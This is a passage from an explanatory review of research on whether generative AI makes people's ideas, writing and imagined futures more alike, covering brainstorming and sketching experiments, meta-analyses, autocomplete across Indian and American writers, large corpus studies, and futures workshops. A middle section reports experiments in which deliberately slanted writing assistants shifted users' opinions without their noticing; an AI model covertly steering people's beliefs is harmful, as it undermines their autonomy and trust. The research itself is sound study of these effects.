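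People can see repetition in their own lists and correct for it. One participant complained that ChatGPT repeated itself: "When I want more, I want different more." But participants couldn't see one another's lists, so they couldn't correct for overlap between them. With ChatGPT, people had reason to feel more creative than before, because they wrote about 15% more ideas, covering 27% more categories, but the number of ideas that nobody else had did not differ significantly between the tools.

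About 86% of the participants pasted the task instructions straight into ChatGPT, which makes overlapping answers more likely. Nearly two-thirds wrote down some of their own ideas before using ChatGPT. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people should start this way, but Anderson and colleagues found no sign that it made people's ideas less similar to the group's. They had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate benefit.

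Because the experiment had no group that worked without a tool, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced variety, the cards increased it, or both. The result for the cards is still surprising, since everyone drew from the same small, fixed deck. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a card leaves the user with work to do. "Turn it upside down" means different things for a jigsaw and a world in fog, and two people will interpret it differently. ChatGPT's suggestions looked like finished answers. On average, people took 64% of the responsibility for ideas they found with the cards and 48% for ideas they found with ChatGPT.

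If unfinished help protects variety, a model that asks questions should reduce variety less than one that supplies answers. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Participants wrote an idea and then refined it with a model that asked questions, made suggestions or took the lead. Ideas became less diverse when the model made suggestions or led, but not when it asked questions. But this exploratory analysis compared each refined idea with the average of the group's original ideas. If the questions had pushed everyone away from that average in the same direction, the measure would have shown more diversity even if the refined ideas had become more alike.

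### Sketching with an image generator

Researchers studied fixation in visual design long before image generators existed. In a classic experiment by Jansson and Smith, designers who had seen an example solution produced about as many designs as those who hadn't, but their designs were more similar to the example. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator would help people avoid imitating an example.

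In a May 2023 study, 60 people with some experience of visual design sketched as many avatars as they could for a kind, loving and intelligent chatbot. All of them saw the same example avatar. For the next 20 minutes, 20 people worked without further material, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could generate pictures with Midjourney V4, then the default version. Together they drew 277 sketches.

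The example had 14 distinctive features. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of these appeared in each sketch, and the fixation score was that number divided by 14. The raters also sorted the sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs. A sketch's originality was the share of the other 59 participants who had drawn nothing in its cluster, so a sketch scored 1 if nobody else had drawn a similar design.

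Participants without any support fixated least on the example. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the example's 14 features without support, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased fixation compared with no support is strong, but the difference between Midjourney and Google Images is small relative to the uncertainty in both estimates. The result is about as consistent with a general effect of looking at pictures as with an effect specific to AI.

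The groups differed a little more clearly in originality, which averaged about 0.86 without support, 0.85 with Google Images and 0.83 with Midjourney. This means that about 8 of the 59 other people had drawn something similar to a typical sketch from the unaided group, compared with about 10 for one from the Midjourney group. Participants with either tool also tended to produce fewer sketches and fewer kinds of design. This evidence is weaker for Midjourney, and some of the effect comes from the time people spent on prompts and pictures instead of drawing.

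The fixation score may also miss part of the effect. Some participants stopped copying the example and started copying Midjourney's pictures, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. Such a sketch can score low on fixation because it no longer resembles the example. The words people chose for their prompts could also cause fixation before they saw any picture.

These findings differ from those of Anderson and colleagues, who saw no narrowing within each person's list. The two results are compatible, because a designer can copy features from an example into every sketch and still draw varied sketches. A review of research on models and creative thinking, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, also separates fixation within a person from loss of diversity across a group, and finds no evidence that a single mechanism causes both. When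 people imagine futures, someone who is fixated may need a break from the pictures, but a group whose members all received the same varied suggestions needs different suggestions for different people.

### A model or a person as the partner

Most of these experiments compare people who have a model with people who have another tool or none. In practice, a model may also replace a colleague. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai and Beaty compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. The pairs found alternative uses for objects and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns responding first.

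The pairs with GPT-4o seemed more creative at first, mainly because the model wrote longer answers. Working with it did not make ideas more original or diverse than working with another person. It also made people's own contributions less creative than those of people with a human partner. Human partners worked together more effectively as the session went on.

PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a separate experiment in which pairs of people had more original ideas than people working with AI or the internet, and became more confident in their creative abilities. Both results are consistent with Lee and Chung's finding that ChatGPT improves on working alone, but they suggest that someone planning a town's future would do better to consult a neighbour than a model, even if either helps.

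### What two meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating something with AI. On average, AI made different people's work more similar (d = 0.334). *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants, most of them about creative performance. From the very few that measured diversity, it estimated that AI reduced diversity (g = −0.86).

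Both numbers express a difference in a common unit, so that researchers can combine studies with different scales:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much scores typically vary within a group. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The signs differ only because de Rooij and Biskjaer measured similarity, which rose, and Holzner and colleagues measured diversity, which fell.

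If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.334 means a randomly chosen piece of work made with AI would score higher on similarity than one made without AI about 59% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%. For an effect of 0.86, it is about 73%, and for writers with one AI idea in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, it was about 65%.

The smaller estimate deserves more weight because it draws on many more results. Effect sizes vary greatly between studies, so one unusual experiment can substantially change an average based on only a few. When Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed earlier data on ideas from people and models, the effect sizes ranged from 0.38, for GPT-3's alternative uses of an object, to 5.54, for some sets of GPT-4's business ideas about reuse and recycling.

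The effect size also depends on how it is calculated. Terwiesch and colleagues scored each idea by its average similarity to all the other ideas in its set. Averaging evens out the differences between ideas, so the standard deviation is small and the effect size large. Dividing the same gap by the wider variation among individual pairs would have given a smaller effect size for the same ideas. An effect size of 5 in one study and 0.4 in another therefore doesn't show that people in the first converged more than ten times as much.

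Results from the same study are also not independent, because they often come from the same participants. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates chance error, variation among results within a study, and variation between studies. This keeps a study with ten measures from counting as ten studies. They found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the effect.

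Convergence was stronger in tasks that restricted what an idea could be about than in very open tests, such as listing uses for an object. Terwiesch and colleagues instead report the largest effects in complex, open-ended tasks, such as finding business ideas for a circular economy. The two descriptions may refer to similar tasks, since a circular-economy business has a fixed subject but many possible forms. Imagining one's town in 2050 also has a fixed subject and many possible answers, so its results might be closer to those for business ideas than to those for uses for an object, though neither analysis tested this.

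An effect of 0.334 would hardly be noticeable in a single workshop, but *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis, calls it "consequential through widespread engagement with similar AI systems". De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of diversity in data from outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. They compare the effect with ordinary fixation, amplified because so many people use similar models at the same time.

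### An experiment in which AI ideas increased variety

Ideas from AI can also make a group's ideas more diverse. In an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries, participants read example ideas and then wrote their own. The examples came from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, and the share from ChatGPT was zero, low or high. A high share, but not a low one, increased the diversity of the group's ideas and the rate at which that diversity changed. The high share did not make individual ideas more creative.

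The comparison group may explain much of the difference from the other studies. Its members read other people's ideas instead of working alone, and this can also cause fixation. Replacing some of those ideas with ChatGPT's may have introduced material that the group would not have produced. Participants also read the AI ideas alongside human ones and had to write something themselves, whereas Lee and Chung's participants could submit ChatGPT's answer unchanged.

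This setup is more like a public consultation, in which residents read earlier proposals before adding their own, than like a person alone with a chatbot. Including a few AI-written futures among those proposals might widen a discussion that had settled on one theme. But if every resident had consulted the same model at home beforehand, their proposals would already be similar.

### After people stop using AI

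De Rooij and Biskjaer found tentative signs that people's ideas remain more similar after they stop using AI. In one experiment, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people produced ideas over several rounds. In the first phase, some saw a list of ideas from a model, some saw a list of strategies for finding ideas, and some saw nothing. In the second phase, everyone worked without the model.

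In the first phase, people who received strategies produced more similar ideas within each round than people in either of the other groups. The diversity of each person's ideas declined from round to round in both groups that had help, but held steady or rose slightly in the group without help. The experimenters also measured diversity across each group by drawing random samples of ideas from different participants, and warned, based on the results, that people may continue to produce similar ideas without the model. People can reuse a strategy for the next object, whereas an idea for one object is of little use for another. For example, someone who has learned from a model to begin every future town with its energy supply may keep doing so without the model.

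In a longer experiment, people did creative tasks over five days, and those with ChatGPT performed better while they had it. When they worked without it on days 7 and 30, their performance returned to its original level, but their work remained more similar to one another's.

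## Writing with AI suggestions in India and the United States

Autocomplete offers suggestions while the writer is still deciding how a sentence should end, whereas people who brainstorm with a chatbot have to open it and ask for ideas. Email programs, word processors and web browsers now include autocomplete, and users usually can't tell the model anything about themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested what happens when such a model's defaults suit one group of writers better than another.

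### Festivals, food and an email to the boss

The researchers recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States through an online research panel. Each person wrote four texts in English, of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave and giving the reason. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with autocomplete, and the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without it. Whenever someone with autocomplete paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which the writer could accept with the tab key.

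The model received the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested to Indian writers was Western in all but one case, and was never the person they ended up writing about. Once a text contained enough Indian context, the suggestions became Indian. The default was therefore strongest at the beginning of a text, when the writer had decided very little.

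Writers accepted only 1,476 of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but AI still supplied an average of 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'.

### Which way the writing moved

Agarwal and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between texts on the same topic. The similarity between an Indian's text and an American's averaged 0.48 when neither writer had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. The table gives the effect of the suggestions, in standard deviations, for this and four other comparisons.

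| Texts compared | Increase in similarity (d) |
|---|---|
| Indians with other Indians, all using AI | 0.26 |
| Americans with other Americans, all using AI | 0.33 |
| Indians with Americans, all using AI | 0.44 |
| Indians using AI with Americans writing alone | 0.22 |
| Americans using AI with Indians writing alone | 0.12 |

The last two rows show how far each group moved towards the other. Similarity alone doesn't show this, because it can rise when either group moves. With suggestions, Indians moved closer to the way Americans write unaided, and Americans moved about half as far towards the way Indians write unaided.

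This evidence is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance. They also treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, although the 2,784 pairs written without AI come from only 53 people. And the Indians' texts contained more AI writing, so they would have moved further even if the model's style lay halfway between the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier use is part of the result, because people writing in a second language have more reason to accept help. That fairly describes what happens in practice, but it doesn't establish that the model's style is American, for which the pizza and Christmas tree examples are better evidence.

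Without AI, Indians repeated words more often than Americans did. With AI, the Indians' vocabulary became more varied and the Americans' stayed the same, so the difference disappeared. By this measure, each Indian text became more varied even as the texts as a group grew more alike.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written alone and 83.5% for texts written with AI. On the email task, which wasn't about anything specifically Indian or American, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have given 55% accuracy on the emails written with AI. Corrected grammar is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

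### Details that went missing

One Indian participant writing without autocomplete described Diwali, the festival of lights, as four days of worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows and setting off firecrackers. Another, with autocomplete, wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and family gatherings in "a time filled with happiness and warmth". The second description mentions lamps and fireworks but not the goddess or the cows, and much of the rest would fit Christmas. Descriptions of biryani differed in a similar way. A participant writing without AI explained the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with date chutney, while one writing with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

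Two descriptions of Ugadi, the Telugu new year, are especially relevant to imagined futures. The participant who wrote without AI explained that eating the dish Ugadi pachadi is a reminder to accept both difficulties and happiness, and described listening to a reading of the almanac to find out "how my future looks" in the coming year. The participant who wrote with AI described the dish as an offering to the gods for their blessing, left out the almanac, and ended with the beginning of "a prosperous year for us".

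Different people wrote the texts in each pair, so we can't know what the second writer would have written without AI suggestions. The second Ugadi text is longer and has details of its own, such as the morning bath and the prayers. The pairs illustrate a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues saw when they read the Indian texts, but the researchers don't report how many texts followed it.

There is less evidence that people changed their choice of subject. Three of the 36 Indians with autocomplete wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it, and the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (13.9% with autocomplete and 12.5% without). Agarwal and colleagues report that a smaller share chose an Indian public figure with AI (44%) than without it (54%). However, in their own list of names, 23 of the 36 people with AI (64%) chose an Indian. The lower figure seems to come from counting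 the 16 different names instead of the people who chose them. By the count of people, the model's Western suggestions did not draw participants away from Indian celebrities. The main change was in how people described the subjects they had chosen themselves.

Indians gained less speed from each suggestion than Americans did. Autocomplete reduced writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could be due to chance, but Indians accepted more suggestions to achieve this. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to correct suggestions in more of their texts (63.5%, compared with 59.4%), but this gap is too small to mean much. Their test treated 100 random resamples of the texts as separate observations, which makes almost any gap look significant. The larger inequality is in what the writers gave up, since the first holiday suggested will often be the one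 an American had in mind, and less often the one an Indian had in mind.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

A person can accept a bland sentence about Diwali to save time without changing how they think of the festival. Naaman, of Cornell University, has also studied with other colleagues whether suggestions change what writers believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is, and others had one set up to argue the opposite. The assistants affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

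A larger study from March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated this with political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the questions included whether schools should use standardized tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should vote. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the position built into the autocomplete. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

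The researchers told some participants before writing, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased, and they didn't notice that their own opinions had changed. A label saying that a tool may be biased is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such changes.

The experiments show that autocomplete can change opinions, but these assistants were slanted on purpose, and ordinary autocomplete may have less effect. A survey straight after the task also can't show how long the change lasts. Persuasion doesn't always make a group more alike. In the social media experiment, the two assistants pushed people in opposite directions, which would widen the range of opinion. Opinions converge when many people use assistants with the same slant. People in the Indian experiment did share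 a slanted assistant, since the first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how suggested wording can lead to ideas. Suggestions arrive while people are working out what to say, and in this study they influenced "what ideas felt natural to pursue next". Writers then adapted the suggested text to their own tone and experience, so the model's framing of the subject became part of their reasoning. The study was not a strict test of cause and effect, but if the explanation is right, a woman who types "In 2050 our harbour will be" and sees "a thriving hub" may go on to write about business even if she deletes the phrase.

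### Style in 880,000 texts

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but they involve short texts with no use outside the experiment. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts to find out whether published writing has changed. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

Most of the texts were stories posted on Reddit (318,490), local news articles from the American site Patch (379,583) and abstracts of computer science papers (80,238). Sourati and colleagues measured how varied each text's vocabulary was and how far apart its grammatically linked words were. They then calculated the variance of these scores for each month from January 2018 to late 2023 for the news articles, and to late 2024 for the rest. A low variance means that the texts from that month were about equally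 complex.

One way they looked for an effect of AI was to fit a line with a possible break at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022:

variance = start + a × months + b × (0 before the launch, 1 after) + c × months since the launch

Here a is the trend before the launch, b is the sudden change at the launch, and c is the change in the trend afterwards. In all three sources, c was negative, so variety declined more steeply, or began to decline, after the launch. In the abstracts, the decline had begun before the launch and became nearly three times as steep. The news articles also showed a sharp drop at the launch. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because thousands of local reporters would have had to adopt it within weeks.

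A break in late 2022 could have many causes, so Sourati and colleagues also estimated how much of each month's text AI had written, using a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then used a Granger test to check whether earlier values of the AI share improved predictions of the variance beyond what the variance's own history allowed. They did for the abstracts, with a lag of five months, and for Reddit, with a lag of 20 months, but not clearly for the news. Although this is usually called a test of "Granger causality", it can't rule out a third factor that affects both the AI share and the variance at different speeds. The Reddit result is also fragile, because a lag of 20 months means estimating 41 numbers from 62 months of usable data.

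The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment on existing texts. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The statistically significant reductions in variance ranged from 21 to 50%. Each rewrite was compared with its original, so changes in authors or topics can't explain the reductions. However, the abstracts seemed to become more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar.

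The claim that rewriting preserved meaning also comes from this experiment. The cosine similarity between original and rewritten text was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and found almost no differences in content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, describes language models as making styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". That is accurate for texts that people had finished before a model polished them. Sourati and colleagues did not measure whether the ideas in the stories, news and abstracts of 2024 were more alike than those of 2018.

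Polishing also removed clues about the author. Computer programs that guess personal traits from writing became about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. For speeches in the US Congress, the score for guessing a speaker's age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. The programs more often attributed rewritten texts to older people, men and Democrats. One lost clue was that younger speakers used slightly more words about the future, though that link was very weak even before rewriting. As in the Indian experiment, writing moved towards the habits of particular groups.

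### Similarity in research papers

Ghauri (2026), in *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop*, describes another study, which covered 419,000 papers from Web of Science, an index of academic journals. It compared papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that they had become more similar in content as well as style. Ghauri also reports that researchers using AI published more papers and in higher-ranked journals.

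Timing alone is weaker evidence for content than for style, because researchers' subjects change for many reasons, including AI itself. *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?* (2025), a study of papers that researchers post online before journal publication, found that AI-related topics had expanded disproportionately. If more people in medicine, law and education write about chatbots, their papers will be more similar in content even if they write every word themselves. The same could apply to the computer science abstracts in the study by Sourati and colleagues, since many more papers on language models might also narrow their vocabulary.

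Ghauri adds that creativity fell below its original level when researchers took the AI away, which can't refer to the published papers. It also differs from the result of a seven-day experiment with students in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). There, creativity fell back only to about its original level, though the ideas of former users stayed more alike. A month later, without ChatGPT, the average similarity of ideas was 0.39 among the 31 former users, up from 0.35 at the start, and 0.33 among the 30 others, down from 0.36. The students were randomly assigned to the groups, so a trend in research topics can't explain the difference, but they did tasks such as finding uses for a sponge rather than research.

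*Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) compares AI-assisted and unassisted papers among 5.65 million articles published from 2021 to 2024 by authors in countries where English is not the main language. After ChatGPT's launch, the assisted papers grew closer in style to those of American scientists. The effect was strongest for teams within a single country whose language is very different from English. Changes that affected all papers equally can't explain the difference between the two groups, as they could in a simple before-and-after comparison, but researchers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

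*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, 2025) addresses part of that problem by comparing individual authors' output before and after the first sign of AI in their manuscripts, alongside the output of similar authors who had not adopted it. It found a large increase in the number of manuscripts. Using the same design to study the similarity of ideas would be a stronger test than comparing all papers before and after 2022.

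The word "equalizer" in the title is a reminder that convergence can help people. A chemist in Seoul may find it easier to be taken seriously if their paper reads like one from Boston, and most readers of chemistry don't mind losing the difference in style. More is lost when an account of Ugadi shifts towards American English in the same way.

Other findings on content are mixed. In a University of Padua thesis, Raccuglia examined more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant convergence in vocabulary or overall meaning, although style had changed. But an analysis of 41.3 million papers found that AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received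 nearly five times as many citations, which gives others a reason to use it too. Scientists could choose from a narrower range of problems even if each of them wrote distinctively.

### A shared style and a shared future

If 200 residents write to the council about how they imagine their town in 2050, and all of them have a model polish their letters, the letters will sound alike. But the futures they describe will still vary as much as before. One resident wants to abandon the harbour to the sea, another wants a wall around it, and a third hopes to have moved away. The council may find it harder to tell that most of those who want to leave are young, and an official who reads ten similar-sounding letters may assume that the other 190 contain nothing new.

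Suppose the residents ask the same model for ideas and then write the letters by hand, with their own jokes and spelling mistakes. The letters will sound like 200 different people, but many may describe the same solar panels and gardens. The stories for 236 countries were similar in this way, with fjords in one and olive trees in another but much the same plot. A measure of writing style would not detect that the ideas are alike.

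Researchers can separate style from ideas by removing differences in style before they compare ideas, as Terwiesch and colleagues did when they had a model rephrase all 400 of their product proposals. In the Indian experiment, the content of the emails was nearly constant while the style could vary, because everyone was making the same request for leave. But the content could still differ, because each writer had to give a reason, such as a sister's wedding or a beach holiday.

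*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of earlier research, argues that language, perspective and reasoning influence one another, so a loss of variety in one can spread to the others. Sourati also expects an effect on people who don't use AI. He told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that if everyone around him wrote and thought in a certain way, he "would feel a pressure to align with them". The opinion experiments support the first step of this argument, that suggested words can change beliefs. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which a whole society's ideas narrow.

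How much a change in style also changes content probably depends on when the model is used. In the rewriting experiment, writers had already decided what to say and finished their texts, so their meaning mostly survived. Autocomplete offers suggestions before writers have made that decision. Replacing "difficulties and happiness" with "a prosperous year" changes both the style and what the writer expects of the year ahead.

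## Workshops and scenario planning about the future

People in a workshop hear one another's ideas and look at the same pictures or scenarios, unlike someone using a model in private. A model's narrow default output can therefore affect several people at once, but they can also notice it together and object. Workshops and professional scenario planning provide the most direct evidence on collective futures because the participants set out to describe a future place or society.

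### Future cities at a Japanese science museum

In September 2025, 31 visitors to a science museum in Japan spent half an hour imagining future cities with the help of image generators. They ranged from elementary school children to people over 60 and worked in eight groups of three to five. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), who study digital signage (electronic displays in public places), asked each group to find uses for it in a future city. For *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, they recorded the discussions and traced how the visitors' ideas changed.

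Each group chose a setting, such as a station or a park. Members wrote down their own ideas for about five minutes before the facilitator showed them a picture of that setting in the future. GPT-5 had made these starting pictures before the workshop, so they contained none of the participants' ideas. As the group talked, the facilitator summarized the discussion in a prompt, usually for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and showed everyone the new picture. The group then discussed that picture, and the cycle repeated two to four times before one member presented the final image to the whole workshop.

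One group of five adults chose parks and roads, and three of them began with ideas about disasters. The first said that people gather in parks after a disaster, so displays there could show news of missing people and supply deliveries. Another wanted road displays to switch from advertisements to evacuation routes, and a third wanted people to be able to look up the information they needed. The other two suggested notices about events at a museum or park, and roads that change colour to direct traffic.

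The facilitator added the disaster ideas to the prompt and explicitly asked for information about missing people and relief supplies. The resulting picture emphasized roads with built-in signage, and the disaster uses were barely visible. One participant asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" The facilitator pointed to something that might have been the park, and the participant made no further contribution in the recording.

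The conversation then moved to traffic lanes, separate space for pedestrians and road markings that update in real time. The person who had suggested the colour-changing roads became central to the discussion. Someone who had earlier talked about disasters added an idea about automated driving. The group's final image showed mainly roads and vehicles, and only the workshop's moderator mentioned disasters when the group presented it.

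Nobody had decided to drop the disaster ideas. Kubota and colleagues point out that their general aim, giving people information that suits the situation, survived in the proposals for real-time traffic guidance. But a city where drivers learn which lane is open is quite different from one where families get help finding missing relatives. A designer who sketches a group's ideas by hand also leaves some out, but knows which ones and can explain why.

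### What the eight groups kept and dropped

The table lists some topics that received less attention in each group as the discussion went on, and some that appeared or became more prominent.

| Group | Received less attention | Appeared or became more prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September, A | Disaster information, park guidance, power requirements | Separating pedestrians and vehicles, flying vehicles |
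| 6 September, B (mostly children) | Advertising, relief of congestion | Widths of roads and sidewalks, small signs |
| 6 September, C | Audio guidance, text in Japanese | Amount of information, surveillance risks, landscape |
| 6 September, D | Safety alerts, citizens' own videos, a future with little need to go out | Landscape, personalized information |
| 7 September, A | Disaster and tourist guidance, cost | Display shapes, shade from displays, solar power |
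| 7 September, B (mostly children) | Translation, entertainment for people who are waiting | Size of displays, glare, power use |
| 7 September, C | Audio and multilingual guidance, noise | Drones, new ways of getting around |
| 7 September, D | Many kinds of vehicle, voice guidance | Landscape, on-site power generation |

Kubota and colleagues conclude that the groups spent more effort on what the city would look like than on what the technology would be for, or how anyone would run and maintain it. Part of the reason is that a still picture can't show sound, and the models of the time struggled with Japanese writing. One participant asked where her idea about crime prevention was, and the facilitator found only a tiny sign reading "Caution" in English. But one idea that was hard to draw stayed in the discussion to the end. A group proposed trees that play music, and the model drew musical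 notes around them.

The evidence is stronger for purposes than for infrastructure. Three groups raised power use or generation only in the later discussions, and another began to worry about surveillance. One of them returned to emergency power after looking back at a worksheet, not because of anything in a picture. The table fits Kubota and colleagues' narrower observation that such questions came up but were rarely discussed at length better than it fits a general claim that people forgot about infrastructure.

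In another group, a picture made people more critical of their own ideas. They had proposed putting displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails, and the model's picture combined these in one flashing city. "I would not want to go to a place like this," one participant said. Another suggested that physical signs might disappear and each person would see only the information they wanted. The group accepted the final image, which had fewer signs and more greenery. It did not show this personalized information, and nobody mentioned the idea in the presentation.

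The models also added things nobody had asked for, and some recurred. Drones, butterflies and semi-transparent displays each appeared in two groups' pictures. A facilitator said of the drones that the AI "seems to generate this on its own" whenever someone asks it for a future scene. Because Kubota and colleagues did not measure how similar the groups' pictures were, this is only a hint that separate groups received the same defaults. The additions could still be useful. One group liked the transparent displays and decided they made sense because they would not spoil the view of the existing city.

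No group worked without AI, so the study can't show how much the pictures caused the discussion to drift from purposes to details. Half an hour of talk about any shared drawing might drift the same way. The starting images may also have set the direction, since they all showed a city full of signs. The facilitators were researchers on the project who wrote the prompts and could choose among several pictures. The lead researcher suspected while running the workshop that the images were narrowing the discussion, and so made a point of looking for cases that didn't fit.

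The participants thought the pictures had helped. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave an average of 2.19 to the statement that visualizing ideas with AI had clarified or broadened their thinking. They also rated the final image closer to the future they had imagined (1.87) than the starting image (1.00). Because they rated both images after the workshop, this could mean either that the pictures had become closer to their ideas or that their ideas had shifted towards the pictures.

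Kubota and colleagues suggest that the group pause between pictures to ask who would use and maintain what it sees, and what is missing. They have not tested this, but a pause would have given the first group a chance to ask for its disaster displays to be restored.

### Utopias and dystopias in Utrecht

Discussion questions did not much help students of technology and innovation at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Their teacher, Chambers, describes the exercise in the blog post *AI images for dreaming or ghosting?*. Each student picked an emerging technology and used AI to make two images of 2060, one utopian and one dystopian. Between attempts, the students discussed how daily life would feel in these worlds, for whom the utopia would be a dystopia, and which worldview lay behind it.

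One utopian image showed corn growing in water as far as the horizon, with factories shaped like giant cobs turning it into fuel. The students said this would solve the shortage of farmland, and accepted that some of the life in the water would "die out". In the dystopian version, mutant corn had overrun a city. Chambers found that many pairs of utopian and dystopian images differed in little except the weather, broken machines and social breakdown. Nearly a quarter of the images contained no recognizable people. Of the rest, 85% showed only white people, although the class had discussed this bias.

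Chambers argues that such pictures present old dreams as new. In another utopian image, books circled the head of a red-haired boy, who absorbed them through his ears. The French artist Jean-Marc Côté had drawn a similar scene in the 1890s, with schoolchildren of the year 2000 wearing helmets connected to a machine fed with books. The corn also recalled an old dream. In the 1970s, Chambers's father had designed small distilleries so that American farmers could make fuel from their crops, but that hope ended in the 1980s, when oil became cheap again and the government withdrew its support.

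These examples don't show that the model caused the repetition. The students thought of the floating corn themselves, and Côté didn't use a computer. Chambers doesn't say how many images there were, and no class did the exercise without AI. Her observation of how the students worked is more informative. They became excited by their first pictures, preferred to adjust them slightly rather than start again, and then made up stories to explain what the pictures showed. Similarly, the picture with the prominent roads led to a discussion about roads at the museum.

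She tried again with a later class, which read her criticisms beforehand. The students threw their first images into a virtual bin. They then worked out the consequences of their technology in three steps, from its direct effects to the effects of those effects, before making new pictures. Some of the results were more nuanced and less obviously biased. But once they returned to making images, their stories again became explanations of the pictures.

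Chambers concludes that AI is very good at showing people the old dreams they already carry, which they can then criticize, but "most likely counterproductive" for developing new ones. Her father's reaction is an example of such criticism. He laughed at the unclimbable stairs around the corn towers, then objected that the picture wrongly suggested making the fuel from edible corn instead of waste or better-suited plants. He had published a paper in *Science* on whether such fuel yields more energy than it takes to make, and few people who see a picture of the future know its subject that well.

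### How varied scenarios were before AI

Professional planners have long tried to avoid repeating familiar futures. In scenario planning, an organization develops a small set of plausible futures and prepares for each. Shell made the method well known in the early 1970s, when its managers worked through a scenario of disrupted oil supply before the 1973 embargo. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that planners want scenarios that differ in structure, not just variations on one base case. But a workshop typically produces only three to five scenarios, often by combining the two most uncertain factors into four stories. Participants may also concentrate on the futures that feel most familiar.

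The results are not very varied even without AI. In Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a policy brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute, most scenarios about sustainable development fit one of six archetypes:

- business as usual
- economic optimism
- reformed markets
- regional competition
- regional sustainability
- global sustainable development

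None of the six is clearly a collapse, one of Dator's four types of future. A model that produced only these six would therefore match the range of most professional work but omit a future that people have good reason to prepare for.

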